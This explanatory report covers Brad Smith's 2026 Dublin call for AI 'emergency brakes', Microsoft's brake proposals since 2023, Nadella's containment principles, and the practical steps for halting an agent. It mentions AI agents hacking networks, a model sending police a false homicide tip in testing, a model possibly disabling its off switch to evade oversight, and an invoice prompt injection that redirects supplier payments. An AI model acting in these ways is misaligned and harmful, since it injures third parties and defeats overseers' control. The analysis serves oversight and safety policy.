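# Brad Smith's call for AI "emergency brakes" at the Dublin summit, October 2026

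## What Brad Smith said in Dublin

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to have built-in brakes that would let people shut them off or at least slow them down. Speaking at the International AI Summit in Dublin on Wednesday 14 October 2026, he said that rogue AI behaviour had made 2026 a "sobering year". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told the summit that recent hacking incidents by AI agents were "early warning shots".

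*AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (The News International, 2026), the fullest account of Smith's Dublin remarks, uses the term "safety brakes". *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the phrase "safety brake or emergency brake" from a BBC interview with Smith released three days before the summit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had written of an "emergency brake" that same weekend. Both terms refer to a way for people to halt an AI system while it is acting.

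Smith's job at Microsoft is law and policy, not engineering. As vice chair and president, he represents the company in public on AI, cybersecurity, privacy and human rights, and leads roughly 2,000 business, legal and corporate affairs staff, according to *Commissioner — Brad Smith*, a profile from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. His call for brakes is therefore best read as a proposal about what rules should require of AI companies. He had called for brakes before. In a 2023 interview in Brussels, he said, "We need safety brakes that will ensure that AI remains under human control" (Pitchers, 2023, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*, Euronews).

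Ireland hosted the summit at the Royal Dublin Society because it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The event also launched a "European AI Innovation Month" that was to end in Brussels on 17 November (The Irish Times, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, gave the opening address. She said that incidents of hacking and so-called rogue AI undermine trust in the technology (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026). The Commission had also asked the large AI companies for safety reports (Zeballos Báez, *Señales de alerta*, 2026). The misbehaviour of AI agents was therefore already on the agenda when Smith and Hassabis spoke.

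### AI agents and frontier models

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The model by itself only produces text. Software around the model finds commands in that text, such as to run a program, open a web page or send a message. It executes them and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. This repeats until the task is complete, the agent reaches a limit, or a person intervenes.

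This is why a brake makes more sense for an agent than for a chatbot. A person still has to decide whether to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent can mistakenly take an action in someone else's computer system, and further actions can follow from it before anyone has looked.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The term is distinct from "agent", since developers can build an agent on an older, weaker model, and a frontier model can be used just to answer questions, without any tools. Smith's proposals to the BBC depend on this distinction. The brake would apply to a system because of what it controls. A separate proposal would have government evaluators sign off frontier models before release because of what those models can do.

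### Hassabis's warning and the incidents behind it

Hassabis, who is also chief scientist at Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the recent incidents were early warning shots because "systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major" (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*, 2026). He said they could become major "looking into next year and the next couple years" unless the industry, individual companies and governments did more to secure the systems. The reasoning is that the same security failures will do more damage as AI agents get stronger.

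Other reports agree on the substance. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google DeepMind Chair* (2026) gave a timeframe of two years, and ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años* (2026), a Spanish-language report from the news agency AFP, gave one or two. Both included the condition that safeguards fail to improve. Hassabis does not say in any of these reports how much damage would count as "major", which makes the forecast hard to check later.

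Hassabis also did not name any incidents in the sentences these reports quote. The News International added the words "hacking incidents" in brackets to explain what "these" referred to. The examples come from the journalists. The News International mentions agents that hacked into networks, and Anthropic's recent discovery that a model had sent police a false tip about a homicide. Constantin adds that Anthropic disclosed the tip in October and that the model sent it during testing. *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026), AFP's report on Smith as published in India by Deccan Chronicle, refers more generally to security incidents during the testing of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

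Unlike hacking into a network, sending a tip to the police doesn't require getting past anyone's defences, because police forces invite tips from anybody. The harm lies in the tip being false. Like a break-in at an outside company, the tip affected people who had no part in the test. Better defences at the receiving end would do little about the tip, but limits on what the agent could reach might have prevented it.

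Hassabis's remedies went beyond security. He said there was a lot of work to do in bringing over ideas from fields such as biology and the nuclear sector, a point The Irish Times used for its headline, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). He said an international regulatory framework would eventually be necessary. In the meantime, he wanted a certification process "proportionate with the risks as we see it", which could change quickly as the technology did.

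Judging by the two News International reports, Smith agreed with Hassabis's diagnosis and demand for action. He treated the year's rogue AI behaviour as serious and said that safety legislation had to keep pace with innovation. Speaking to reporters the day before, he had placed responsibility on companies and governments together. His proposal to the BBC that government evaluators approve frontier models before release is also close to Hassabis's certification. But Smith does not repeat the phrase "early warning shots" in either report, or share Hassabis's prediction of major incidents within one or two years.

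Smith was the blunter of the two about the industry. "No company or technology should be above the law," he said, but he added that regulation had to be sensible and balanced and take innovation into account. He said some companies were allergic to regulation and needed to get over it.

### The order of events, 10 to 15 October

Smith spoke at the summit at the end of several days in which Microsoft's two most senior executives made overlapping arguments in different places, and their arguments are easy to confuse in later accounts.

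Before Smith spoke in Dublin, Nadella set out seven principles in an essay on X on Saturday 10 October. He argued that "we must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start". He then made the comparison with an emergency brake, saying that any authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task". Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, quotes the passage and reads Nadella as pushing back against President Donald Trump's call for AI companies to regulate themselves. But in the passage Nadella calls for containment technologies "that we need to standardize on", and an industry can agree on a standard without legislation.

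On Sunday 11 October the BBC released its podcast interview with Smith, and by Monday news sites in several countries were reporting it, mostly for his complaint that milk and washing machines face more safety rules than AI. Constantin lists three measures that Smith proposed: the brake, a legal requirement to write incident reports when AI agents break into systems, and government sign-off for frontier models, which he called the biggest and most important. Smith thought voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough. He thought the United Kingdom was best placed to lead, partly because people in Washington view London differently from Brussels. Three days later he made the case for regulation at an event of the EU presidency.

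Smith then spoke to a group of reporters in Dublin on the eve of the summit, according to AFP's text as Deccan Chronicle printed it. He urged companies and governments to move quickly on "real and effective safety standards" that the public could trust, and said that companies needed to "step up and do more". AFP reported the remarks on Tuesday 13 October, and Digital Journal published the story online that evening, before the summit opened, as *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026). The remarks are easy to mistake for his summit speech because Deccan Chronicle ran the same story on Wednesday, when he was speaking at the summit.

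Smith probably gave the details of the brake at the Tuesday briefing. The News International's report describes the brake directly after his remarks to journalists, as the first of Microsoft's recommendations, and Deccan Chronicle's subheading says he outlined the company's safety proposals at the briefing. The News International's subheading, however, says Smith pushed for safety brakes "at the Dublin summit", and he may well have repeated the call on stage. His lines about a sobering year and about companies and the law are from Wednesday.

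The Irish Times covered the summit on 14 October and published an article on Smith's views about AI and jobs the next day. In *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026), Smith said that AI's effect on the jobs market may take that long and that the industry must face regulation to keep people safe. He evidently wanted the safety rules soon, although he expected the economic change to be slow.

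### What Smith specified about the brake

The table separates Smith's three statements and adds Nadella's for comparison. "Not specified" means that the reports of that statement give no answer.

| Statement | What people could stop | Who would stop it | On what trigger | Under what legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella's essay, 10 October (Sunil) | A model in the middle of a task | Any authorised person | None needed: "always" | Not specified; containment technologies to be standardised |
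| Smith to the BBC, 11 October (Constantin, Sunil, Prifti) | Any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure | The companies running the models, with a brake in the cloud infrastructure as well | AI that somehow escapes control, or potentially harmful activity | Global safety rules would require companies to provide the brake; penalties not specified |
| Smith to reporters in Dublin, 13 October (The News International) | AI systems, above all those that control critical infrastructure or an automated process | "Users" | "If necessary"; no test specified | Safety standards like those of other industries; whether by law not specified |
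| Smith at the summit, 14 October (The News International) | AI systems; no further detail | Not specified | Not specified | New safety laws in general; nothing specific to the brake |

Smith's BBC wording has the clearest scope, but it fits the year's incidents poorly. A model that sends a false tip to the police during a test controls neither an autonomous device nor critical infrastructure. Nor does an agent that breaks into another company's network, unless that network runs something like a power grid. Smith discussed break-ins separately in the BBC interview, under the duty to report them and tell the victims. In Dublin he said that AI systems in general should have the brake, and that it is more important when they control critical infrastructure. Nadella's wording is the widest, since "a model mid-task" covers almost any agent at work. A law based on the BBC wording would therefore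 leave out most of what Hassabis was warning about, while one based on Nadella's would extend to office software.

*Το γάλα και τα πλυντήρια ρούχων υπόκεινται σε περισσότερους κανόνες* (Prifti, 2026), in the Greek edition of HuffPost, gives some support to a broader reading of the BBC interview. It reports Smith as saying that companies need emergency brakes so that they can stop or slow AI if it somehow gets out of control, and that sentence doesn't mention infrastructure. Smith may have meant the brakes to apply generally and picked infrastructure as the worst example. If so, the Dublin remarks are the better guide to the proposal.

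The statements also differ on who would control the brake. Smith told the BBC that it should sit with the companies running the models and in the cloud infrastructure, the rented data centres on which most large models run. Microsoft is one of the biggest providers of that infrastructure, so the proposal would place a duty on Smith's own company and give it the power to halt other companies' AI systems. The "users" in the Dublin version could be those same companies, a hospital or water utility that has bought an AI system, or an ordinary customer. They would need different controls, because a utility can stop the one system it operates, while a cloud provider can cut off the computers on which many customers' systems run, including those working properly.

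Smith was vaguer than Nadella about when to stop a model. Nadella would let an authorised person stop it at any moment, without needing a reason. Smith's phrase "if necessary" and the idea of AI getting out of control imply that something has to go wrong first, and that somebody has to notice it and decide that it is bad enough. That decision is hard when the system runs part of an electricity network, because a sudden stop may itself do damage. This is presumably one reason Smith spoke of slowing a system down as well as shutting it off. Slowing also differs from Nadella's "pause", because a slowed system goes on acting, whereas a paused one halts altogether but can later resume.

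The largest gap concerns the law. According to Sunil's account of the BBC interview, Smith asked for rules requiring companies to provide an emergency brake. A company could comply with such rules by installing a brake, yet leave a profitable system running through an incident. In the reported statements, Smith does not say whether a government could order a stop, how quickly the company would have to comply, or what would happen if it refused.

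## Microsoft's safety-brake proposals since 2023

Microsoft published a much fuller version of the idea in *Governing AI*, a policy paper of 25 May 2023 with a foreword by Smith. The paper set out a five-point plan for regulating AI. The second point was a legal requirement for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and traffic control.

The paper was partly a reply to the White House, which had recently asked AI companies for commitments on safety. A week earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told Congress that the most capable AI models should need a licence. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computers, endorsed licensing and wanted a new agency to run it. The licence would govern which models companies could build and release, and the brake would apply to systems already in operation.

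### What the 2023 blueprint required

In outline, the government would decide which systems need a brake, developers would build it in, operators would test it, and the systems would run only in licensed data centres.

Microsoft started from the sectors that the US government already treats as critical, of which the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists 16. It did not want a brake on every AI system in those sectors. Office productivity tools and customer service agents would be exempt, even at a power company. As a starting point for discussion, Microsoft suggested covering systems that

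- take decisions or actions affecting large networked systems;
- process or direct physical inputs and outputs;
- operate at least partly on their own; and
- pose a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

The "and" implies that a system would have to meet all four conditions, as software that opens and closes valves across a city's water network does. Like Smith's later BBC wording, the conditions would usually exclude an agent that breaks into another company's computers, because such an agent neither reads sensors nor moves anything physical.

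Developers would have to design the brake into the system. Its form could vary, but the system would have to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate if it behaved in a way that nobody intended. The 2023 brake would therefore be partly automatic, though a person could also stop the system. The obvious weakness is that a fault in the system's decisions may also affect its ability to detect that they are going wrong. Microsoft proposed brakes at several levels, which helps as long as the same fault can't disable all of them.

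The paper is inconsistent about who must build the brake. In the foreword, Smith gives the job to the operators of these systems, but the detailed proposal gives it to the developers. The difference matters when a water utility buys a system from a software company, since the utility can rarely redesign it. Smith settled the point in September 2023, when he told the US Senate that developers should build the brake and that the organisations using the system should prove they can operate the brake.

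Operators would test the system in the setting where they planned to use it, even if the underlying model had already passed its developer's tests. Microsoft wanted each component verified as well as the whole, and human control to be "provable" at all times. That is a very high standard, because a test can't show that staff could stop the system in situations they haven't tried. Microsoft expected the operator, the data-centre company and the regulator to work closely together on this.

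Microsoft proposed that licensed data centres provide a second brake. To get a licence, an operator would need a separate way to intervene if the brake in the application failed. It would also have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. For sensitive uses, it would have to know who its customers were, as banks do under money-laundering rules.

As in 2026, the duty would have fallen on Microsoft, whose Azure cloud ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. But a large cloud company could meet such a rule more easily than a new competitor. Microsoft partly answered that objection by saying that a licence holder need not be a giant cloud provider, and that an infrastructure operator could build its own data centre and qualify.

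The government would therefore define the class of systems, put the duties into law, ensure that operators carried out their tests, and license the data centres. None of these steps would give it the power to order a halt. A regulator could presumably threaten to withdraw a licence, but that is a slow way to deal with a system that is already doing damage. Microsoft's original proposals, like Smith's in 2026, did not specify who could order a halt.

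Microsoft also considered whether a highly capable AI system might work around its brakes, or predict how people would respond and plan for it. It cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, which had found that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's model Claude was capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. These tests covered two models in early 2023 and didn't measure how well a brake would hold against a stronger one. Microsoft acknowledged this limit by calling for continued research and testing. By October 2026, as Deccan Chronicle noted, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Those incidents make the 2023 results a poor reason for confidence, though they don't show that a model can defeat a brake.

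### Lifts, buses and trains

Smith's main argument for the brake is historical. Microsoft's blueprint describes Elisha Otis's demonstration of a safety brake for lifts at the World's Fair in New York in 1854. Otis cut the cable holding his machine above a crowd, and the brake caught it at once. The public came to trust lifts, and city building codes later made the brakes compulsory. Citing circuit breakers, school buses, high-speed trains and aircraft as further examples, Microsoft argued that a society can accept a dangerous machine if the law requires a brake and the right people will use it quickly.

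This argument is sound as a matter of law, since governments did make these devices compulsory and the industries did well, but it is weaker as a matter of engineering. Otis's brake works only because a stopped lift is safe. The passengers may be stuck between floors for an hour, but they won't fall. A bus stopped at the side of the road is also fairly safe, and so is a stationary train, unless it is in a burning tunnel. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition that a machine can enter after a failure without doing further harm, and a brake makes a machine safe only if standing still is such a state.

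Microsoft's list of examples includes aircraft, which can't stop in the air. The aircraft devices in the blueprint, ground-proximity detectors and collision-avoidance systems, are warning systems rather than brakes, and pilots respond to them by changing course. An AI system that runs an essential service is more like a plane than a lift, since people depend on the service continuing.

A brake also needs a trigger. Otis's elevator brake engaged when the cable lost tension, and a circuit breaker trips when the current gets too high. Each responds to one physical quantity with a known limit, but "unintended behaviour" is not such a quantity. For a system with a narrow job, engineers can approximate it by setting limits, such as the highest load allowed on a power line. For a general-purpose agent, which may do thousands of different tasks, someone first has to establish what it was supposed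 to be doing.

### An AI system that balances a power grid

The electricity grid, one of Microsoft's standard examples, clearly shows the problem with stopping. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When power stations produce less than customers use, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its standard value, 50 hertz in Europe. If it falls too far, protective equipment starts to disconnect customers and power stations, and each lost power station makes the shortage worse.

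Suppose a region is using 20,000 megawatts on a winter evening, with demand rising by 40 megawatts a minute. An AI system directs 2,000 megawatts of batteries and gas-fired plant, all of it running, to keep the grid in balance. Someone in the control room sees strange commands and shuts the system down. The effect depends on what the batteries and gas plants do without instructions. If they hold their last setting, the region will be 400 megawatts short after ten minutes. If they switch off, it loses 2,000 megawatts at once, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Grid operators keep reserves for such shocks, so neither case has to end in a blackout, but in both the brake would have created a new emergency.

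A better brake would first block new commands from the AI system, then pass control of the batteries and gas plants to a simpler controller that follows fixed rules, and only then shut down the model. The simpler controller would probably waste fuel and money, but it would keep the power on while engineers found out what had gone wrong. It would also need its own safe schedule, because the last commands from a faulty or hijacked system may be causing the damage.

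Such a fallback is reliable only if it is tested regularly. The controller needs up-to-date grid data when it takes over, and staff need to remember how to run the grid without the AI system, a skill they will lose without practice. An operator that practises the handover only in a simulator, or at night when demand is low, learns little about how it would work on a winter evening when demand is high. If every handover is expensive, managers will also be tempted to delay the next one.

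Microsoft's second brake makes a fallback more important, because a data-centre company that cuts off the computers can't tell from its own equipment whether the grid is ready to do without them. If it acts alone, it causes the abrupt stop that the control room has to avoid. Microsoft wanted operators, data centres and regulators to coordinate, which would help, and "disengage" can be read to include an orderly handover. Microsoft also described the brakes as fail-safe systems within a wider approach to safety. But none of the four steps requires a fallback or a test of what happens after the stop.

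Slowing a system down, the gentler option that Smith has mentioned since 2023, also needs care. A grid controller that reacts late may correct for a shortage that has already passed and create a surplus. A safe way to slow the controller would be to limit the size of each adjustment without delaying its reactions.

The comparison with lifts suits an ordinary office agent better than the infrastructure Microsoft proposed the brake for. Stopping an agent that is drafting a report or searching a database usually just leaves the task unfinished.

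### From Brussels to *Terminator*, 2023 and 2024

Smith took the proposal to Europe a month after the blueprint, while EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. On 29 June 2023 Microsoft published a European version of its argument, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*. In it, Microsoft pointed out that Europe was already debating rules that would make developers of high-risk AI systems responsible for safety measures. Smith gave his Euronews interview in Brussels the same day.

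In that interview, Smith told Pitchers that people should have brakes "at multiple layers", and that if they did that well, they would recognise that AI was not an existential risk, meaning a danger to the survival of humanity. This leaves open how dangerous AI would be without the brakes. The headline omits the condition and has Smith saying simply that AI is not an existential risk. Smith also said he fully expected a voluntary code of conduct for AI to become mandatory, and that this would be a good thing, although it was worth getting the code right first.

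In August, Smith attended a business summit in New Delhi, and the broadcaster CNBC aired an interview with him the following Monday. He said that governments, armed forces and other organisations using AI to automate "say, critical infrastructure" had to keep humans in control, so "that we can slow things down or turn things off" (Taylor, 2023, *Microsoft president Brad Smith warns A.I. could be weaponized*). By adding "say", he made infrastructure one example, whereas the blueprint had limited the proposal to it. He also had misuse by people in mind, and called AI a tool and a weapon, a phrase he would use again to the BBC in 2026.

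Smith gave the most precise version in his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a framework for an AI law with an independent oversight body and a licensing system. Smith supported it and set out the brake again, repeating the four conditions for high-risk systems almost unchanged but applying them to "highly capable" AI. Developers would build the brake, while deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) would test it periodically and be "accountable for proving" that they could operate it. The data centre would remain the second brake.

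Smith conceded in the testimony that relatively few AI systems yet had the kind of control over critical systems that would require a brake. He wanted the rules anyway, because the technology was moving fast. This is a fair argument for starting early, since regulators would need years to define the systems and license the data centres. Because few systems would have needed a brake, the 2023 proposal would have imposed few duties on AI companies at first.

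In late November, Smith still linked the brake to critical infrastructure, in remarks Tech.co published just after a week of turmoil at OpenAI. Microsoft also reissued the blueprint as *Governing AI: A Blueprint for India*, again with safety brakes as the second point.

Smith gave the most dramatic account of the danger in a 2024 interview with the Spanish newspaper El País. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator*, he said that an emergency brake was meant to address "what people often describe as an existential threat to humanity", a runaway AI that tries to control people or wipe them out. He compared this with the *Terminator* films and about 50 others in which humans win by turning the machine off. He concluded that people need a way to slow AI or switch it off, especially where it runs an automated system such as critical infrastructure.

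He had made the same point more briefly to Global News, saying, "Let's learn from art." Films are weak evidence, though. Humans in films find the off switch because the story needs an ending, and a machine that plans to exterminate people would have good reason to disable the switch first. Smith was seriously arguing that a way to turn AI off should exist before anyone needs it. He did not explain how a brake would work on a system that was trying to prevent its use, the question Microsoft had raised and postponed the year before.

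Smith treated the brake in both the El País interview and his Brussels remarks as the means of keeping an extreme danger from becoming real, although headlines made one interview sound reassuring and the other alarming. He told El País that the most advanced technology on the planet should have at least as much safety regulation as a carton of milk, an early form of a line from October 2026. He also warned against "onerous administration" that would raise costs, which Microsoft could bear but start-ups might not.

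### What Smith wanted from lawmakers in 2026

Smith appeared to change his mind about legislation during 2026. In February he told a summit in India that AI companies know the right thing to do while governments debate laws (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). Eight months later he told the BBC that voluntary pledges were no longer enough.

The February report is weak evidence of a reversal. The statement that companies "don't need laws" to do the right thing is Hersey's paraphrase, and the areas Hersey names are child safety and the future of work, not brakes or frontier models. Smith had also long held that companies should act well and that governments should legislate. According to Taylor, he said in the August 2023 CNBC interview that Microsoft had been asking companies to "do the right thing" and also asking for new laws. Because a company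 can act without waiting for a law and still want one, the fairest reading is a difference of emphasis for a different audience and subject.

Smith's July remarks are better documented and concern an actual stop. In June, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to hold back the public release of its GPT-5.6 models. The restrictions had eased by the time Nolan (2026) interviewed Smith for *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, but the government had not published a standard for either decision.

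Smith thought the government was right to act on the information it had about Fable, and he agreed that frontier models need an assessment before release, but he objected to how the government acted. He said officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market, and when Anthropic refused, export control was the only regulatory tool they could find. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he told Nolan. He described the result as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". By then, an executive order in June had set up a US review of new models before release, but the review was voluntary.

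The government took a product away from everyone who used it, including people whose systems were working properly, whereas a safety brake would halt one system that had gone wrong. The withdrawal still showed what can happen when a service stops without a fallback. A British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost access to crucial technology overnight. Smith said in the same interview that foreign customers would not buy American services without "continuity of supply". Anyone who offers both brakes and continuity has to explain what customers will use while a brake is on. In July Smith spoke of technology assurance, but the interview contains no such plan.

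In Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026), Smith also criticized companies that wanted a treaty to slow AI down while they kept developing it. He wanted regulation that would let development continue.

Two of the three measures that Smith proposed to the BBC in October 2026 had precedents in 2023. Microsoft proposed a brake that year, and government approval of frontier models closely resembles the licence it wanted then, which included testing before release. The third measure, a duty to tell victims about break-ins, has no counterpart in the 2023 brake and licensing proposals. In June 2023 Smith was content for companies to begin with a voluntary code, but by October 2026 even the recent White House accord was not enough for him, according to Constantin.

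In Dublin, Smith said that "no company or technology should be above the law." He had written almost the same words in his earlier foreword to Microsoft's blueprint, which said that no company is above the law and no technology should be.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2026 compared

Microsoft set out its 2023 brake proposal in a long policy paper and in Senate testimony, while Smith's 2026 version appears in news reports of interviews and speeches. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog category had no new paper on brakes by 27 October 2026, and its posts that month were about education and libraries. If a detail from 2023 is missing in 2026, Smith may therefore have dropped it, or he or the reporters may not have had room for it. Nadella's position also needs separating from Smith's, especially since headlines such as *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026) put the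 two men's statements side by side.

| Point | Microsoft and Smith, 2023 | Smith and Nadella, October 2026 | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Highly capable, partly autonomous systems that control critical infrastructure | Smith to the BBC: autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. Smith in Dublin: AI systems, above all in infrastructure. Nadella: any model in the middle of a task | The wider wording is documented. That Smith wants a brake on every agent is inferred |
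| Trigger | The system shows unintended behaviour, which it must be able to detect | Smith: AI escapes control, potentially harmful activity, or "if necessary". Nadella: an authorised person's decision at any time | The change of wording is documented. That Smith no longer wants automatic detection is inferred |
| Operator | The organisation using the system, with the data centre as a second layer | Smith: companies running the models, the cloud and, in Dublin, "users". Nadella: any authorised person | The cloud's role is documented in both years. A shift of the main duty from the organisation using the system to the company running the model is inferred |
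| Legal form | US legislation, with licences for data centres and for highly capable models | Smith: global safety rules and government approval of frontier models, with the UK leading. Nadella: standardised containment | The call for global rules led by the UK is documented. That Smith has given up data-centre licences is inferred |
| View of the danger | Infrastructure failure, and an existential risk that good brakes would prevent | Smith: rogue behaviour that has already happened. Nadella: a model that people must assume is compromised | The statements are documented. That the year's incidents changed Smith's view of the danger is inferred |

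Smith was already talking about safety brakes for more than infrastructure before the incidents of 2026. In Dublin he described infrastructure as the most important case but not the only one, which closely matches what he told El País in 2024. As early as August 2023 he was using infrastructure as an example. His formal proposals were narrower than his spoken remarks, and reporters in 2026 mostly quoted the remarks.

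Nadella's wording breaks with the 2023 text. In 2023 Microsoft named customer service agents and office productivity tools as low-risk software that did not need the same safety measures. Nadella would let an authorised person stop either of them mid-task. Agents are the likely reason, because software that only drafted an answer in 2023 may now send it, change a customer's account and go on to the next case. In September 2026 the company wrote in *Responsible AI in 2026* that its governance had to "evolve with these agentic capabilities". With such software, it is more often difficult to make sure a stop reaches everything the agent has started than to deal with the state in which the stop leaves things.

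## How a running AI system can be stopped from outside

*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) is the fullest account of the emergency brake that Microsoft gave that October. Nadella wrote it for organisations that run AI models, whereas Smith was mostly addressing governments. The essay mentions neither Smith nor legislation, so using it to fill the gaps in Smith's proposal requires an inference. That inference is reasonable, because both men lead Microsoft and used the same image on the same weekend, but Smith may have had a much simpler device in mind.

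### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Nadella argues that engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a frontier model's output to specific training data or weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Companies still give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He concludes that a company remains responsible for what a model does on its behalf, whatever the model's developer has promised. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, has this warning directly below the headline.

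Nadella's answer is to treat models as an insider risk, the danger from someone who already has legitimate access to a system. A bank, for example, gives its payments clerk a personal login, caps the sums the clerk can transfer, records every transaction and blocks access to systems the job doesn't require. Even an honest clerk needs these controls, because the clerk may make a mistake or a criminal may steal the login. Nadella applies the same reasoning to closed models, which only their developers can distribute, and to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He sets aside alignment, the problem of giving a model the right aims, and asks for engineering that protects a company even if alignment has failed.

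That engineering separates the model from the harness and the action space. The harness is the software that carries out the model's commands. The action space is the set of actions the agent may take, such as reading a mailbox or making a payment of up to £500. If the £500 limit appears only in the model's instructions, a model that misreads them can exceed it, but a payment system that enforces the limit will reject any larger payment, whatever the model writes. Nadella traces the idea to a 1970s security principle that no program may bypass or alter the controls on its own permissions.

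He has less confidence in monitoring what models write about themselves. He insists that people should be able to read a model's reasoning, and rejects "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people can't read, as an excuse for secrecy. But he accepts that written reasoning may not reflect what produced an action. Nadella recommends using a second model to check the first, but this may leave a company with one opaque model checking another, which he calls "nested black boxes".

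The essay ends with seven principles:

- Model diversity: no important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should be responsible for checking its own work.
- Observation: every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read.
- Verifiability: companies should test the whole system continuously, including its behaviour during failures and attacks.
- Independent controls: the organisation using a model should decide what the model can access and do.
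- Independent auditability: no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence for judging it.
- Containment: companies should assume that a model is compromised, limit it from the start, and let an authorised person pause it or shut it down mid-task.
- Incident disclosure: companies should promptly tell the people affected by a failure and share the lessons with the industry.

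Nadella includes two different safeguards under containment. Limits on files, networks and actions apply all the time, while a brake does nothing until someone uses it. A company could have strict limits but no quick way to stop a model, or the reverse. It needs both, because the limits determine how much damage a model can do before someone stops it.

*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk replied to the essay. Some coverage narrowed the proposal, such as Prokerala's *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake, warns firms against trusting advanced models* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS that describes a way to halt models "if they behave unexpectedly". Nadella's sentence has no such condition, so his brake would be more useful in the first minutes of an incident,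 when nobody knows what is happening.

The comparison with insiders has limits. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, each working faster than a human clerk, and an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others. Companies also control their staff partly through later audits and the threat of dismissal, neither of which does much to stop an agent that can empty an account within hours. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in Nadella's advice. It sells the identity and device-management software that would enforce many of these controls, so a customer who followed the advice might depend less on the model's developer and more on Microsoft.

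### From the warning sign to a safe state

Nadella does not describe how an agent would be stopped, but the main steps follow from how agents work. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices. It reads incoming email, updates suppliers' details in the accounts and schedules payments through the company's bank. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden text that instructs the agent to replace several suppliers' bank details with the fraudster's own. Security specialists call this a prompt injection.

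Before an AI agent can be stopped, a person or a monitoring system has to notice that something is wrong. A fixed rule might raise an alarm when the agent changes more than five bank accounts in an hour, or a second model might spot a suspicious instruction in the agent's records. If both miss the problem, it may go unnoticed until an unpaid supplier calls two weeks later.

A person then has to decide whether the alarm justifies a stop. The changes might be genuine, for example because a bank has closed and its customers have moved elsewhere. The person on duty needs enough information to judge this, and permission to stop the agent without first asking a director. If the company hasn't settled who has that permission beforehand, staff will spend the first part of the incident looking for someone who can approve the stop.

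Stopping the model mostly means stopping the harness, the software that sends it requests and executes its commands. A model can't pay anyone by itself, so once the harness stops, the agent takes no new steps. The company that hosts the model can achieve the same effect by refusing the agent's requests. Neither measure necessarily stops a program that the agent has already started. If the agent launched a script to update 3,000 supplier records, the script may keep running, and so may any other agent to which it has handed part of the task.

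The company therefore has to withdraw the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. This takes time because many services accept an access key until it expires, perhaps an hour later, without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. The agent may also have created new keys or accounts. If it was using an employee's login, the company has to lock out the employee as well.

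The agent stopped on Wednesday, but the payments it scheduled for Friday are already in the bank's system and will still go out unless staff cancel them. Staff also have to find and cancel any delayed emails and overnight jobs. They need their own access to the bank to cancel the payments, because they have just withdrawn the agent's.

Getting back to a safe state takes the longest. Restoring last week's copy of the accounts would remove the fraudster's changes but also undo every correct change since then. Staff have to separate the two and then arrange for people to process invoices by hand. If the agent controls equipment, the company needs at this stage the kind of fallback that a power grid would require.

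The company has to start keeping records before anything goes wrong, because it needs them to find the queued payments and the altered accounts. A hasty shutdown can destroy evidence, since an agent's working files and recent history may exist only in a temporary environment that disappears when the agent ends. The brake therefore can't work properly without the tamper-proof evidence of every action that Nadella demanded, which would also help later investigators.

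### Pausing, shutting down and blocking

Nadella's phrase "pause or shut down" covers two different actions. A pause halts an agent but preserves its working files and its record of the task, so that it can resume. A shutdown ends the run, and anyone who still wants the task finished has to start again, often with work that the first run left half done.

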